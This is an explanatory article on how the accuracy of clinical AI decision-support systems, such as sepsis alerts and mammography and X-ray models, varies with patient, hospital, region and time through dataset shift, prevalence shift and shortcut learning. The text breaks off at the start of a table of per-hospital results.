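# Context sensitivity and specifiability of clinical AI decision support

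## What are clinical decision-support systems, and what is their context?

A clinical decision-support system is software that gives a clinician a risk score, an alert, a diagnosis or a recommendation about a patient. Researchers built the first ones in the 1970s, according to *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing*, and many now run inside hospitals' electronic records and ordering systems. Most of their output is routine, such as a warning that a dose is too high or an estimate of the chance of a dangerous infection.

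Whether a clinical decision-support system gives the right advice depends partly on the patient and the setting. A dose that suits one patient can harm another whose kidneys are failing, and a risk score that works well in one hospital may raise mostly false alarms in another. Context means everything about the patient, the setting, the region and the time that affects which output is right, whether or not the system receives it as input. Context sensitivity is the degree to which a system's outputs, or their correctness, change with context. A specification is an explicit statement, made before use, of what a system should do under which conditions, and specifiability is the degree to which such a statement can capture the right behaviour. The more the right output depends on context, the harder it is to specify, because someone has to anticipate more circumstances.

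### Rules, predictive models and language models

Most systems in use still follow rules that experts wrote. For example, PharmaCheck, a hospital tool for preventing adverse drug events, has a typical rule that raises an alert when a doctor prescribes the anticoagulants apixaban or rivaroxaban to a patient whose creatinine clearance, a measure of kidney function, is below 30 millilitres per minute (*Development and assessment of PharmaCheck*). Anyone can read that rule and work out what the system will do for a given patient. Challen (2019), in *Emerging Safety Issues in Artificial Intelligence*, adds that such rules have a known origin, ideally in published evidence. But the rules are coarse, and *Generative artificial intelligence in graduate medical education* notes that their alerts often come at the wrong moment and capture the clinical context incompletely.

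Developers build a predictive model by fitting a mathematical function to the records of past patients whose outcomes they know, rather than by writing the rule themselves. The function turns a patient's data into a probability or a class. The official US definition depends on this learning from data. *Decision support interventions*, guidance from ONC, the federal office for health information technology, covers models that "derive relationships from training data". As worded, the definition also includes language models. The first version of the well-known Epic Sepsis Model, from the records company Epic Systems, was a regression with fixed coefficients. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* describes the second version, released in 2022, as an ensemble of decision trees trained locally, so the function now differs between sites under the same product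 name.

A language model is a generative model that answers open-ended requests in text. Clinicians can use one to summarise a long record or propose possible diagnoses, and, unlike older rule-based software, it can work from free-text notes, as *A roadmap for medical large language models* explains. Howell, Corrado and DeSalvo (2024), in *Three Epochs of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, stress that a plain instruction is enough to change what the model does, without retraining. For example, a request to write a note for a specialist produces very different text from a request to write it for the patient's mother. The same request can also produce different text on different occasions, which makes it difficult to describe the system precisely in a trial protocol, as Fosset, Pensier and colleagues (2026) point out in *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation*.

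### One sepsis alert, step by step

Sepsis is an uncontrolled response to infection that damages the organs. It is a common target for prediction because it kills about 11 million people a year and treatment works better the earlier it starts. The University of California San Diego runs a neural network called COMPOSER in two emergency departments to predict sepsis. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) describes the system in enough detail to follow an alert from start to finish.

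Every hour the software pulls each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medication from the electronic record. If the data differ too much from the model's training data, it returns "indeterminate". Otherwise it returns a risk score for the onset of sepsis within the next four hours. The team set the alert threshold at a score that would catch 80% of septic patients. When a nurse opens the chart of a patient above the threshold, an alert appears with the main factors behind the score. The nurse can answer that there is no suspected infection, that treatment is already under way, or that the doctor will be notified immediately. The doctor then decides whether to give antibiotics. Once the nurse answers, the alert stays silent for 8 or 12 hours.

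The departments received about 235 alerts a month, fewer than two per nurse, and nurses chose to notify the doctor in over half of the cases. In-hospital mortality among septic patients was 9.5%, compared with the 11.4% that Boussina and colleagues projected from earlier months. This is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study had no parallel control group. The fall was also statistically significant at only one of the two hospitals, which could be due to chance or to a difference between the hospitals.

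The score is one step in this process, and the other steps depend on local habits. The designers sent the alert to nurses because nurses open charts often, whereas an emergency doctor with 15 to 20 patients might miss it. In a hospital where nurses work differently, the same score could arrive too late to help the patient.

### Counting right and wrong alerts

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the second Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four US health systems. Their results for the University of Michigan, scaled down to 1,000 patients, illustrate the usual measures. Of the 1,000 patients, 41 develop sepsis. With the threshold at a score of 14, the system flags 25 of those 41, along with 163 of the 959 who do not develop sepsis.

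| Measure | Meaning | Michigan, per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Share of patients who have the condition | 41 of 1,000 (4.1%) |
| Sensitivity | Share of patients with the condition whom the system flags | 25 of 41 (about 60%) |
| Specificity | Share of patients without the condition whom the system does not flag | 796 of 959 (83%) |
| Positive predictive value | Share of alerts that are correct | 25 of 188 (13%) |

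The last row tends to surprise people. A specificity of 83% sounds respectable, yet roughly seven alerts in eight are false, because patients without sepsis so heavily outnumber those with it. The general formula is:

Positive predictive value = (prevalence × sensitivity) / (prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity))

The standard teaching example is a mammogram with 90% sensitivity and a 9% false-positive rate, in a population where 1% of women have breast cancer. Out of 1,000 women, 9 of the 10 with cancer test positive, but so do about 89 of the 990 without it, so a positive result means cancer only about 9% of the time. Most physicians cannot do this calculation, according to studies cited in *Boosting for insight and/or boosting for agency*. The resulting percentage, called the positive predictive value, depends on both the system and the prevalence of the disease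 in the population tested, so no vendor can promise it for the software alone.

Two further measures, discrimination and calibration, assess the scores themselves, without a threshold. Discrimination is how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC, which runs from 0.5 (chance) to 1 (perfect). Michigan's AUROC of 0.82 means that in about 82 of 100 random pairs of one septic and one non-septic patient, the septic patient has the higher score. Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated model gives 100 patients a 10% risk each, about 10 of them turn out to have the condition.

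A model can rank patients well by risk but estimate their probabilities badly. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, illustrate this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant and has an AUROC of 0.91. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, because the ranking would stay the same. But a woman with a 90% chance of cancer would get an estimate of 0.9%, and a surgeon who trusted it would choose the wrong operation.

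The threshold, by contrast, comes from a judgement about harm. Surgeons often use 10% for ADNEX, which Van Calster and colleagues explain means accepting up to nine women having advanced surgery for a benign tumour for each woman who has it for a malignant one. When the developers asked clinicians from different countries, the thresholds they gave ranged from 5% (19 unnecessary operations per necessary one) to 40% (three for every two). More data about tumours would not settle this disagreement, because it is about how bad each mistake is, and that judgement can vary with the patient's wishes and the health system's resources. The threshold therefore depends partly on context, even when the model is identical everywhere.

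The same score can also mean different things at different hospitals. The Epic score threshold that caught 60% of septic patients was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. Some difference is expected because each site had tuned the model on its own patients, but a hospital that copied another's threshold could get an alarm that works very differently.

### Four layers of context

The patient is the nearest layer of context. Under the PharmaCheck rule, for example, the same prescription is routine for one patient but calls for a warning in another because of one laboratory value.

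The context also includes the hospital and its equipment. At Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable X-ray machines from different manufacturers and had different rates of pneumonia among their patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* reports that a neural network could distinguish the two departments' images with 100% accuracy.

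A system's performance can also depend on the region where it is used. *Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* covers 275,900 mammograms, on which the sensitivity of one AI system ranged from 76.9% to 85.7%. Within the United Kingdom, it ranged only from 76.9% to 79.9% across three makes of machine. The investigators attributed the wider spread to differences between regions.

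The fourth layer of context is time. In 2016, international guidelines changed the definition of sepsis from one based on signs of inflammation to one based on failing organs. As Fosset and colleagues point out, a model trained on the old definition keeps predicting sepsis as clinicians used to define it. This is one form of dataset shift, a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it is applied to.

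In all four layers, only some of the context reaches the system as input. *Artificial intelligence in health care* (Habli, Lawton and Porter, 2020) discusses the AI Clinician, a research system from Imperial College London that uses 48 items in the record to recommend fluids and blood-pressure drugs for septic patients. Some fluid losses never enter an electronic record, so the system could recommend more fluid for a patient who any clinician at the bedside can see is already waterlogged. *One Patient, Many Contexts* (Li, Reis and colleagues, 2025) calls this kind of output a contextual error, meaning that it looks reasonable based on the record but ignores a decisive fact about the patient or setting.

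Supplying the missing context can help a great deal. The San Diego group later gave COMPOSER access to the doctors' and nurses' notes, which contain symptoms and examination findings that the structured data lack. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes this version, which combines the three kinds of software. The predictive model scores every patient. If the score is in an uncertain middle range, a language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of conditions that resemble it, and a fixed rule then determines whether the findings justify an alert. On past patients, positive predictive value rose from 22.6% to 52.9%, while sensitivity barely changed, from 72.9% to 72.1%. A live test gave similar figures. The language model on its own did much worse, with a sensitivity of 34.4%, though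 it was Mixtral 8x7B, an open model well behind today's.

### Wanted and unwanted sensitivity

A system can also receive context that nobody meant to give it. The Mount Sinai images contained information about the make of the machine as well as the patient's lungs, and a network trained on such images can use both. Evaluators therefore need to check both whether outputs change with the context and whether each change is intended or a fault.

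Dosing by kidney function is the clearest case where a system's recommendation should change with the patient. Damaged kidneys clear many drugs slowly, so the right dose of these drugs falls as kidney function falls, and a system that recommended the same dose for everyone would be consistent but dangerous. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* summarises a hospital study by Chertow and colleagues in which software that showed prescribers the adjusted dose raised the share of appropriate doses from 54% to 67%.

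By contrast, a score should not depend on the brand of scanner, since the brand has no effect on whether a woman has cancer. *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system* compares one mammography system on machines from two vendors. The median score was 5.83 on one and 4.86 on the other. The AUROC was nearly equal (0.93 and 0.92), so the system was about as good on both at ranking women with cancer above women without it. But at the same threshold, it detected 90.1% of cancers on the first vendor's machines and 81.8% on the second's. Differences between the two groups of women examined may explain some of that gap.

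A British screening programme allows a clearer comparison because its population stayed much the same while the settings and software changed. With the vendor's threshold, the AI system recalled 48.3% of women for further tests, and local calibration reduced this to 13.0%. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a later upgrade to the mammography machines' software roughly tripled the recall rate, and the programme needed a separate threshold for each software version. Some variation between machines does not come from the AI. In the retrospective study *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, cancer detection differed notably between devices even when radiologists worked without AI, and the study found no clear explanation.

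Unwanted sensitivity persists because it often improves accuracy during development. If the sicker patients in a hospital tend to go to one scanner, a model that recognises the scanner will predict illness better *in that hospital* and score higher on ordinary accuracy tests. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* reports that, from hip X-rays alone, neural networks could identify the brand of scanner almost perfectly (AUROC 0.98) and could often detect whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79). The fracture model performed moderately well, at 0.78, but when the researchers tested it on images chosen so that fracture risk was balanced across patient traits and hospital routines, it fell to 0.52, which is no better than guessing.

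Both kinds of sensitivity make a system's behaviour hard to specify in advance, for different reasons. Wanted sensitivity makes the specification long, because it has to cover many combinations of facts about a patient. Ten yes-or-no facts already make 1,024 combinations, and most clinical facts are not yes-or-no. Habli and colleagues observe that older safety-critical software, such as the programs in infusion pumps and pacemakers, stayed predictable because engineers defined its functions tightly and left clinicians to interpret complicated patients. Decision support takes over part of that interpretation, which creates a gap between what people intend the system to do and what they manage to write down.

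Unwanted sensitivity leaves the statement incomplete, and its writers may not notice. They would write "ignore the colour scheme of the X-ray" only if they knew that the colour scheme mattered. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's machines stored their images with black and white reversed. The researchers discovered this only when they inspected the images by eye, after the network had told the two departments' images apart.

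## How does a change of context alter an output or make it wrong?

A change of context can cause errors in two ways. Sometimes the data that reach the system change and the output changes with them, even though the patients are no different. This happened when a software upgrade roughly tripled recalls in the British breast-screening programme. In other cases the data and the output stay the same, but the output becomes wrong because the data now mean something else.

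Something close to the second case happened at the University of Michigan's hospital in the spring of 2020. Fever had been useful evidence of bacterial sepsis before the pandemic, but COVID-19 patients had fevers for a different reason. The Epic sepsis model raised so many false alerts that the hospital's AI committee switched it off in April. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call this an extreme example and warn that many shifts are subtler. Staff notice a flood of false alerts, but other failures can go unseen. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2026), in *dashi*, use the term "silent failure" for a system that keeps producing predictions without warning after its statistical assumptions stop holding.

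### Covariate, prevalence and concept shift

Let X stand for the data a system receives about a patient and Y for the thing it predicts, such as sepsis or no sepsis. The joint distribution P(X,Y) describes how often each combination of data and outcome occurs in a population. Dataset shift means that P(X,Y) differs between the development data and the place of use. Probability theory allows two ways of splitting it:

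P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X) = P(Y) × P(X|Y)

Here P(X) is how common each set of findings is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of the disease given the findings, which a predictive model estimates. P(Y) is the prevalence, and P(X|Y) is how common each set of findings is among patients with and without the disease. In each standard type of shift, one factor changes while the other factor in its pair stays fixed. The pairs are P(X) with P(Y|X) and P(Y) with P(X|Y).

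In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, but the probability of the outcome given those inputs, P(Y|X), does not. For example, a model built on younger patients may be used on an older population. Its estimates may then be wrong because its training data included few old patients and it has to extrapolate. If it had learned the true risks at every age, each estimate would still be right.

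In a prevalence shift (many papers call it label shift or prior shift), P(Y) changes but P(X|Y) does not. For example, flu is far more common in January than in July, but patients who have it look much the same in both months.

In a concept shift, P(Y|X) changes while P(X) stays the same. The supplement to the letter by Finlayson and colleagues cites a cardiovascular risk model whose predictions drifted from the observed rates, apparently mainly because more people were taking statins. A given age, blood pressure and medical history came to indicate a lower risk than before. The 2016 redefinition of sepsis is also a concept shift, because it changed which patients counted as having the condition without changing their vital signs.

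*A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) also lists the remaining possibility, in which P(Y) stays fixed and P(X|Y) changes. This happens when new imaging equipment produces a different picture of the same disease.

These types overlap. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) equals P(Y) × P(X|Y) / P(X), so a change in prevalence alone also changes the risk associated with a given set of findings. A hospital that sees its model overestimating risk can't tell from that alone whether the disease has become rarer, treatment has improved or a machine is giving different readings, and the remedies differ. Butler and colleagues give a fictional example of a sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. Analysts notice that the inputs are distributed differently and reweight the data, but this barely helps because the problem comes from the hospitals using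 different monitoring equipment. The right fix is to calibrate the measurements.

Several aspects of context often change at once. In the training data for an AI system that reads chest X-rays, 48.4% of images were abnormal. When the system was used at Phu Tho General Hospital in Vietnam, 27.9% were abnormal, and the mix of equipment was also different. Many of the abnormalities it missed there were rib and collarbone fractures, which had made up 0.46% of its training examples (*Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*).

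### Where shifts come from

The types above describe how the numbers change. For a hospital trying to spot trouble early, knowing which kinds of event to watch for is more useful. Finlayson and colleagues group these events into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour.

Changes in technology can make a model's output wrong. Older tests for troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, were positive almost only during a heart attack, but newer, more sensitive tests are positive in many other conditions. A model that treats any detectable troponin as a sign of a heart attack therefore needs revising. Another model, which predicted deaths in intensive care, suddenly became less accurate when the hospital replaced its data system, because the new system stored identical measurements in a slightly different form. Researchers got the model working across both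 systems by changing how they fed in the data. A study of 18 million adults, cited in the supplement, found that when US insurers and hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international disease codes, the apparent prevalence of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%.

Population and setting change when, for example, an urban hospital buys rural practices, a new disease appears, or a new treatment becomes standard. Behaviour can change faster. After Medicare introduced new codes and payment categories for sepsis, recorded cases of severe sepsis rose 2.8-fold almost immediately and reported mortality among these patients fell, as one would expect if hospitals had started to record milder cases. Patients change their behaviour too. When Angelina Jolie made her breast cancer risk public, more women referred themselves for genetic testing,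 which changed the mix of patients that clinics saw.

Butler and colleagues treat changes of definition as a separate category because the meaning of data can change even when their quality does not. COVID-19 had no diagnostic code until April 2020, so hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. A model trained on those records learns a version of "pneumonia" that includes COVID-19.

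### The same test where the disease is rarer

The effects of a prevalence shift are the easiest to calculate. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2023) uses a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% for illustration. Suppose a system with these figures moves from a specialist clinic, where 20% of patients have the disease, to general practice, where 2% do.

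| Per 1,000 patients | Prevalence 20% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 200 | 20 |
| Correct alerts | 160 | 16 |
| Patients without the disease | 800 | 980 |
| False alerts | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 160 of 240 (67%) | 16 of 114 (14%) |

The software and its ability to tell sick patients from healthy ones are the same in both columns, but the share of alerts that are correct falls from two in three to one in seven.

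The gap can be even wider in real data. The pneumonia study that included Mount Sinai also used X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% of images showed pneumonia, compared with 34.2% at Mount Sinai. With the threshold set to catch 95% of cases at each site, a network trained on X-rays from both had a positive predictive value of 49% at Mount Sinai and 1.5% at the NIH (*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*). The network's specificity was also lower at the NIH, but that explains little of the gap, because the NIH figure would still have been only about 2% with Mount Sinai's specificity.

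If prevalence is the only thing that changed, predicted risks can be corrected without retraining the model. The calculation is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not:

new odds = old odds × (odds of disease in the new population / odds of disease in the old population)

A patient whose predicted risk was 30% under the old prevalence of 20% has odds of 0.30/0.70, or 0.429. The old population's odds are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, and the new population's are 0.02/0.98, or 0.0204. Multiplying 0.429 by 0.0204/0.25 gives odds of 0.035, which is a risk of about 3.4%. The reasoning behind the formula is that the patient's findings multiply the odds of disease by 1.7 in both populations, but the starting odds are much lower in the new one.

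The correction matters most when a score is compared with a treatment threshold. A clinic that treats anyone with a true risk above 10% would treat this patient in the first population but not in the second. With uncorrected scores, it would need a threshold of 58% to get the same effect. The AUROC depends only on ranking, so it does not show that the scores need correcting.

The formula assumes that P(X|Y) is fixed, so that patients with the disease look the same in both places, as do patients without it. It also needs the original risks to be well calibrated. Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar (2019) point out in *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* that modern neural networks are not well calibrated, so developers have to calibrate them first.

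Godau and colleagues tested a correction of this kind on 30 medical imaging tasks. They trained networks, calibrated them on balanced data and then made some classes up to ten times as common as others in the test data. Without the correction, calibration got worse as the imbalance grew, and thresholds tuned on the development data were no longer the best. With the correction, calibration error stayed close to zero, and the average penalty for wrong decisions fell by 25%. The correction needed only an estimate of the prevalence at the new site, and a somewhat inaccurate estimate still worked. Yet of the 53 papers they found that had used the same datasets, only one mentioned recalibration.

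These tests created the imbalance by resampling the same images, so the assumption that only prevalence differs held by design. In practice it often fails. Hospital patients have usually been referred by a general practitioner and are further along in their illness, while the same disease in general practice is earlier and milder. The two groups then differ in how the disease looks as well as how common it is, and correcting for prevalence alone will leave some of the error.

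### How care leaks into the data

So far X has stood for facts about the patient. But a hospital record also reflects what the staff did, and staff act on what they suspect. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 common laboratory tests, whether someone had ordered the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later, regardless of the test result.

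Agniel and colleagues found that the timing of a test often predicted survival better than its result. Of patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% survived for three years, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 pm. The first group did worse because doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night for patients who seem well. By contrast, having a cholesterol test, which doctors order at routine check-ups, was associated with better survival. Timing was a better predictor than the result in 118 of the 174 tests where either one improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. The study looked at only one type of test at a time, so timing would probably matter less in a model with hundreds of inputs.

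Agniel and colleagues argue that analysts should not treat the decision to order a test as noise, because it reflects a clinician's worry, which is real information about the patient. They are right that it improves prediction in the hospital where the data come from, but the improvement depends on how that hospital orders tests. If the hospital adopts a standard set of orders that includes the test for every admission, the order stops reflecting anyone's worry, and a model that relied on it will overestimate risk for patients who are doing well.

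Treatment creates a more dangerous problem, because data from treated patients can hide the risk they would face without treatment. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a large US project in the mid-1990s. The project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One method produced readable rules, one of which was that patients with asthma had a *lower* risk of dying. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A system that used the rule to decide on admission would have sent asthmatic patients home.

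The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression on one dataset. The team still chose logistic regression for use on patients because, although they could have repaired the asthma problem in the networks, they could not see what other such patterns the networks had learned. When Caruana and colleagues later applied a newer, readable type of model to 14,199 patients from the project, it also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. They suspect that these patients, too, got earlier and more aggressive care.

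The model estimated how likely patients were to die given the care they received, but doctors deciding whom to admit needed to know how likely patients were to die if sent home. The data contain little evidence about this for asthmatic patients, because hospitals rarely sent them home. Whether the model's output is right therefore depends on how it is used. *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (Caruana, 2022) observes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to forecast what will happen under normal care.

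What gets recorded about a patient can depend on the care they receive. *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making* gives the example of albumin, the more expensive of two fluids for sepsis. Patients who get albumin are more likely to have a billing code for sepsis, while those who get the cheaper fluid tend to have the code only if they are severely ill. Selecting patients by the code therefore means comparing albumin patients of mixed severity with sicker patients who got the cheaper fluid, which makes albumin look better than it is.

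### Shortcuts in images

An X-ray shows the body directly, but it also contains clues to the hospital it came from. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) showed that a network could correctly identify the source of 99.95% of the NIH images and 99.98% of those from Mount Sinai. One clue was the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but even without it, most regions of an image were enough to identify the hospital.

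Because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai images, recognising the hospital was an easy way to predict pneumonia. Part of that difference came from labelling, since a Mount Sinai image counted as positive even if the radiologist only mentioned pneumonia as a possibility. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave an AUROC of 0.861. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on the pooled images, but within a single hospital, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it reached only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH.

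To test whether the difference in prevalence was the cause, the researchers then built sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% while varying how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 on images from a third hospital system in Indiana. When nearly all the pneumonia was at Mount Sinai, it scored 0.899 on the pooled images and 0.641 in Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases, so those estimates are rough, but the network did worse there with all four uneven sets than with the even one. On the uneven sets, it had learned to rely partly on which hospital an image came from.

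Skin markings can also cause this kind of failure, known as shortcut learning. The supplement by Finlayson and colleagues describes a commercial melanoma detector that was tested on the same skin lesions before and after they were marked with a surgical marker. Its specificity differed by up to 40%. A dermatologist who marks suspicious spots before photographing them would get different results from a family doctor who does not. According to the 2026 review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, researchers still report models that rely on scanner artefacts and embedded labels, although auditing tools now look for them.

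### One patient over a single night

Context also changes within a single patient's stay, often faster than it changes between hospitals. When a patient with pneumonia first reaches an emergency department, no laboratory results exist yet, so the system has to handle missing values. Many medical datasets store an unmeasured value as 0 or as normal. In the pneumonia data that Caruana and colleagues used, 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0. Their model assigned a lower risk to patients without a measurement of urea nitrogen, a blood test of kidney function, presumably because doctors order it less often for patients who look healthy.

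For the man in the emergency department, the gap means only that his blood is still on its way to the laboratory. His score starts too low, then jumps when the result arrives at 9:30 pm, although nothing in his body has changed. A result missing after one hour is different evidence from one missing after three days, by which time the staff have probably decided that he doesn't need the test. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, found that sicker patients tend to have more data. Among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic care, those in the fourth class of a standard scale of ill health had laboratory results on about five times as many days as those in the healthiest class.

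At 11 pm the doctor gives the patient antibiotics, oxygen and a drug to lower his fever. His temperature and oxygen level improve, so a score that uses only the current readings falls, even if the infection is as bad as before. If the system instead takes the treatment as an input, the score may rise, because patients on antibiotics in past data were sicker. The system's own alert may also have prompted the treatment, which makes its later scores still harder to interpret. Treatment can mislead a system that reads chest X-rays too. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, and many of the NIH images labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show the tube. A network can learn to detect the tube, which is easier to see than the collapsed lung. It would then do well at any hospital on patients already being treated, but could miss the condition in untreated patients,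 who need the diagnosis most.

The timing of a blood test can change what its result implies about a patient. Agniel and colleagues found that patients with a normal white cell count less than a day after a previous test had a three-year survival of 78.9%, compared with 95.3% for patients with a *high* count who had gone at least a year without one. A score that uses each result in isolation would treat the normal count as reassuring. Earlier values can also change what a result means. A creatinine level that is ordinary for someone with long-standing kidney disease is an emergency in a patient whose level was half that the day before.

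Developers can give the system more of the relevant context by including earlier values, treatments and the time since the last test as inputs. But some of this information, such as how often the ward repeats a blood test, also reflects local habits that differ elsewhere.

### Which relations should survive a move

Deciding which inputs to trust requires some idea of what causes what. Butler and colleagues propose drawing this as a graph before building the model. Arrows run from causes to effects, and an extra node represents the setting, with an arrow to everything the setting can change. A relation should still hold in a new setting if the setting does not influence the steps that produce it.

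They apply this to predicting whether a patient will have severe dementia within two years. Two candidate inputs are p-tau217, a biological marker of Alzheimer's disease, and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for its symptoms. Both are related to the outcome because they follow from the same damage to the brain, but the prescription also depends on the clinic. At a clinic where doctors prescribe donepezil only for advanced symptoms, a prescription means that severe dementia is probably close. A model trained there would badly overestimate the risk at a clinic where doctors prescribe the drug at the first signs, when severe dementia is probably years away. The marker is the safer input because it does not depend on the clinic in this way.

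The same reasoning sorts the other examples.

| Relation a model might use | Should it survive a move? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance of a skin lesion and melanoma | Yes | Different cameras, or patients at an earlier stage |
| Ink marks on the skin and melanoma | No | Doctors' marking habits |
| p-tau217 and later dementia | Yes | A different way of measuring it |
| Donepezil and later dementia | No | Prescribing policy |
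| A blood test at 4 am and death | No | Ward routines and standard orders |
| Asthma and survival of pneumonia | No | Who gets intensive care |

The direction of cause and effect also helps to predict which type of shift will occur. Smoking causes lung cancer, so if a model that predicts cancer from smoking moves to a region with more smokers, each smoker's risk should stay roughly the same and only the number of high-risk patients should change. When a model infers a disease from signs that the disease causes, as in reading an X-ray, a change in the disease's prevalence will alter the risk that goes with each sign, and the odds correction is the right response. If the move changes how the disease produces the sign, or how a machine records it, adjusting for prevalence will not help.

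Some correlations appear only because of who is in the data. Suppose that 10% of people have severe heart failure, 10% have severe asthma, and the two are unrelated. A hospital admits anyone with either condition. Out of 1,000 people, it admits 190: 100 with asthma, 10 of whom also have heart failure, and 90 without asthma, all of whom have heart failure. In the hospital's records, asthma appears to protect strongly against heart failure. Butler and colleagues describe a milder version of this in models that predict readmission for heart failure. The link would be weaker at a hospital with looser admission rules, so the model's estimates would be inaccurate there. Giving more weight to the kinds of patient that the hospital tends to turn away can correct the distortion, but this requires data about people who were never admitted, which the hospital may not have.

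The graph is only as accurate as the knowledge used to build it. Butler and colleagues acknowledge that causal graphs of real systems are often incomplete or wrong, and that some influences, such as professional norms and budget decisions, may be impossible to describe this way. Dropping an unstable input is also not always the best choice. Donepezil prescriptions carry information, and if two clinics prescribe in nearly the same way, a model that ignores them loses accuracy without any benefit. The developers need data from the new clinic to find out how different the two are.

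## How much does accuracy vary between hospitals, patient groups and years?

The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-documented case, because hundreds of US hospitals have used it and outside researchers have tested it repeatedly. Epic released the first version in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 in the model's documentation.

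### The first version at Michigan

Researchers at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an AUROC of 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, it flagged 18% of all patients but missed 67% of those who developed sepsis. Only 12% of its alerts were correct. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, it flagged only 183 whom doctors had not given antibiotics in time, so it added little to what staff had noticed themselves.

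In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, researcher Karandeep Singh gives two reasons for the gap between the AUROC of 0.63 and Epic's figures. Epic counted every case that hospitals billed as sepsis, and billing practices differ between hospitals. It also dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to those of US health agencies. Singh said Epic's analysis was not wrong, because the two sides disagreed about what to count. Some of the fall in AUROC therefore comes from a stricter test, and the study can't show how much comes from the change of hospital.

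Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reports Epic's reply that a higher threshold would suit doctors and nurses better because it would reduce false positives. It would reduce them, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the septic patients and left the AUROC at 0.63.

A sepsis alert is most useful if it arrives before staff suspect sepsis. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested whether the model could do this, using 77,582 hospitalisations at the same medical centre. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, staff had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores.

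| Scores included | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before staff ordered any of these tests or treatments | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the model performs slightly worse than chance. One likely reason is that the first version used antibiotic orders as an input, so its predictions partly reflected the doctor's existing suspicion of infection. Having less data early in a stay may also explain some of the fall. Changing which scores were counted moved the AUROC by 0.40 within a single hospital, more than any difference between hospitals described below.

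### Nine hospitals with the same model

A later study compared the first version at nine hospitals in one network, using more than 800,000 encounters between January 2020 and June 2022. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) obtained the figures for each hospital from that study's researchers for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*.

| Hospital | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
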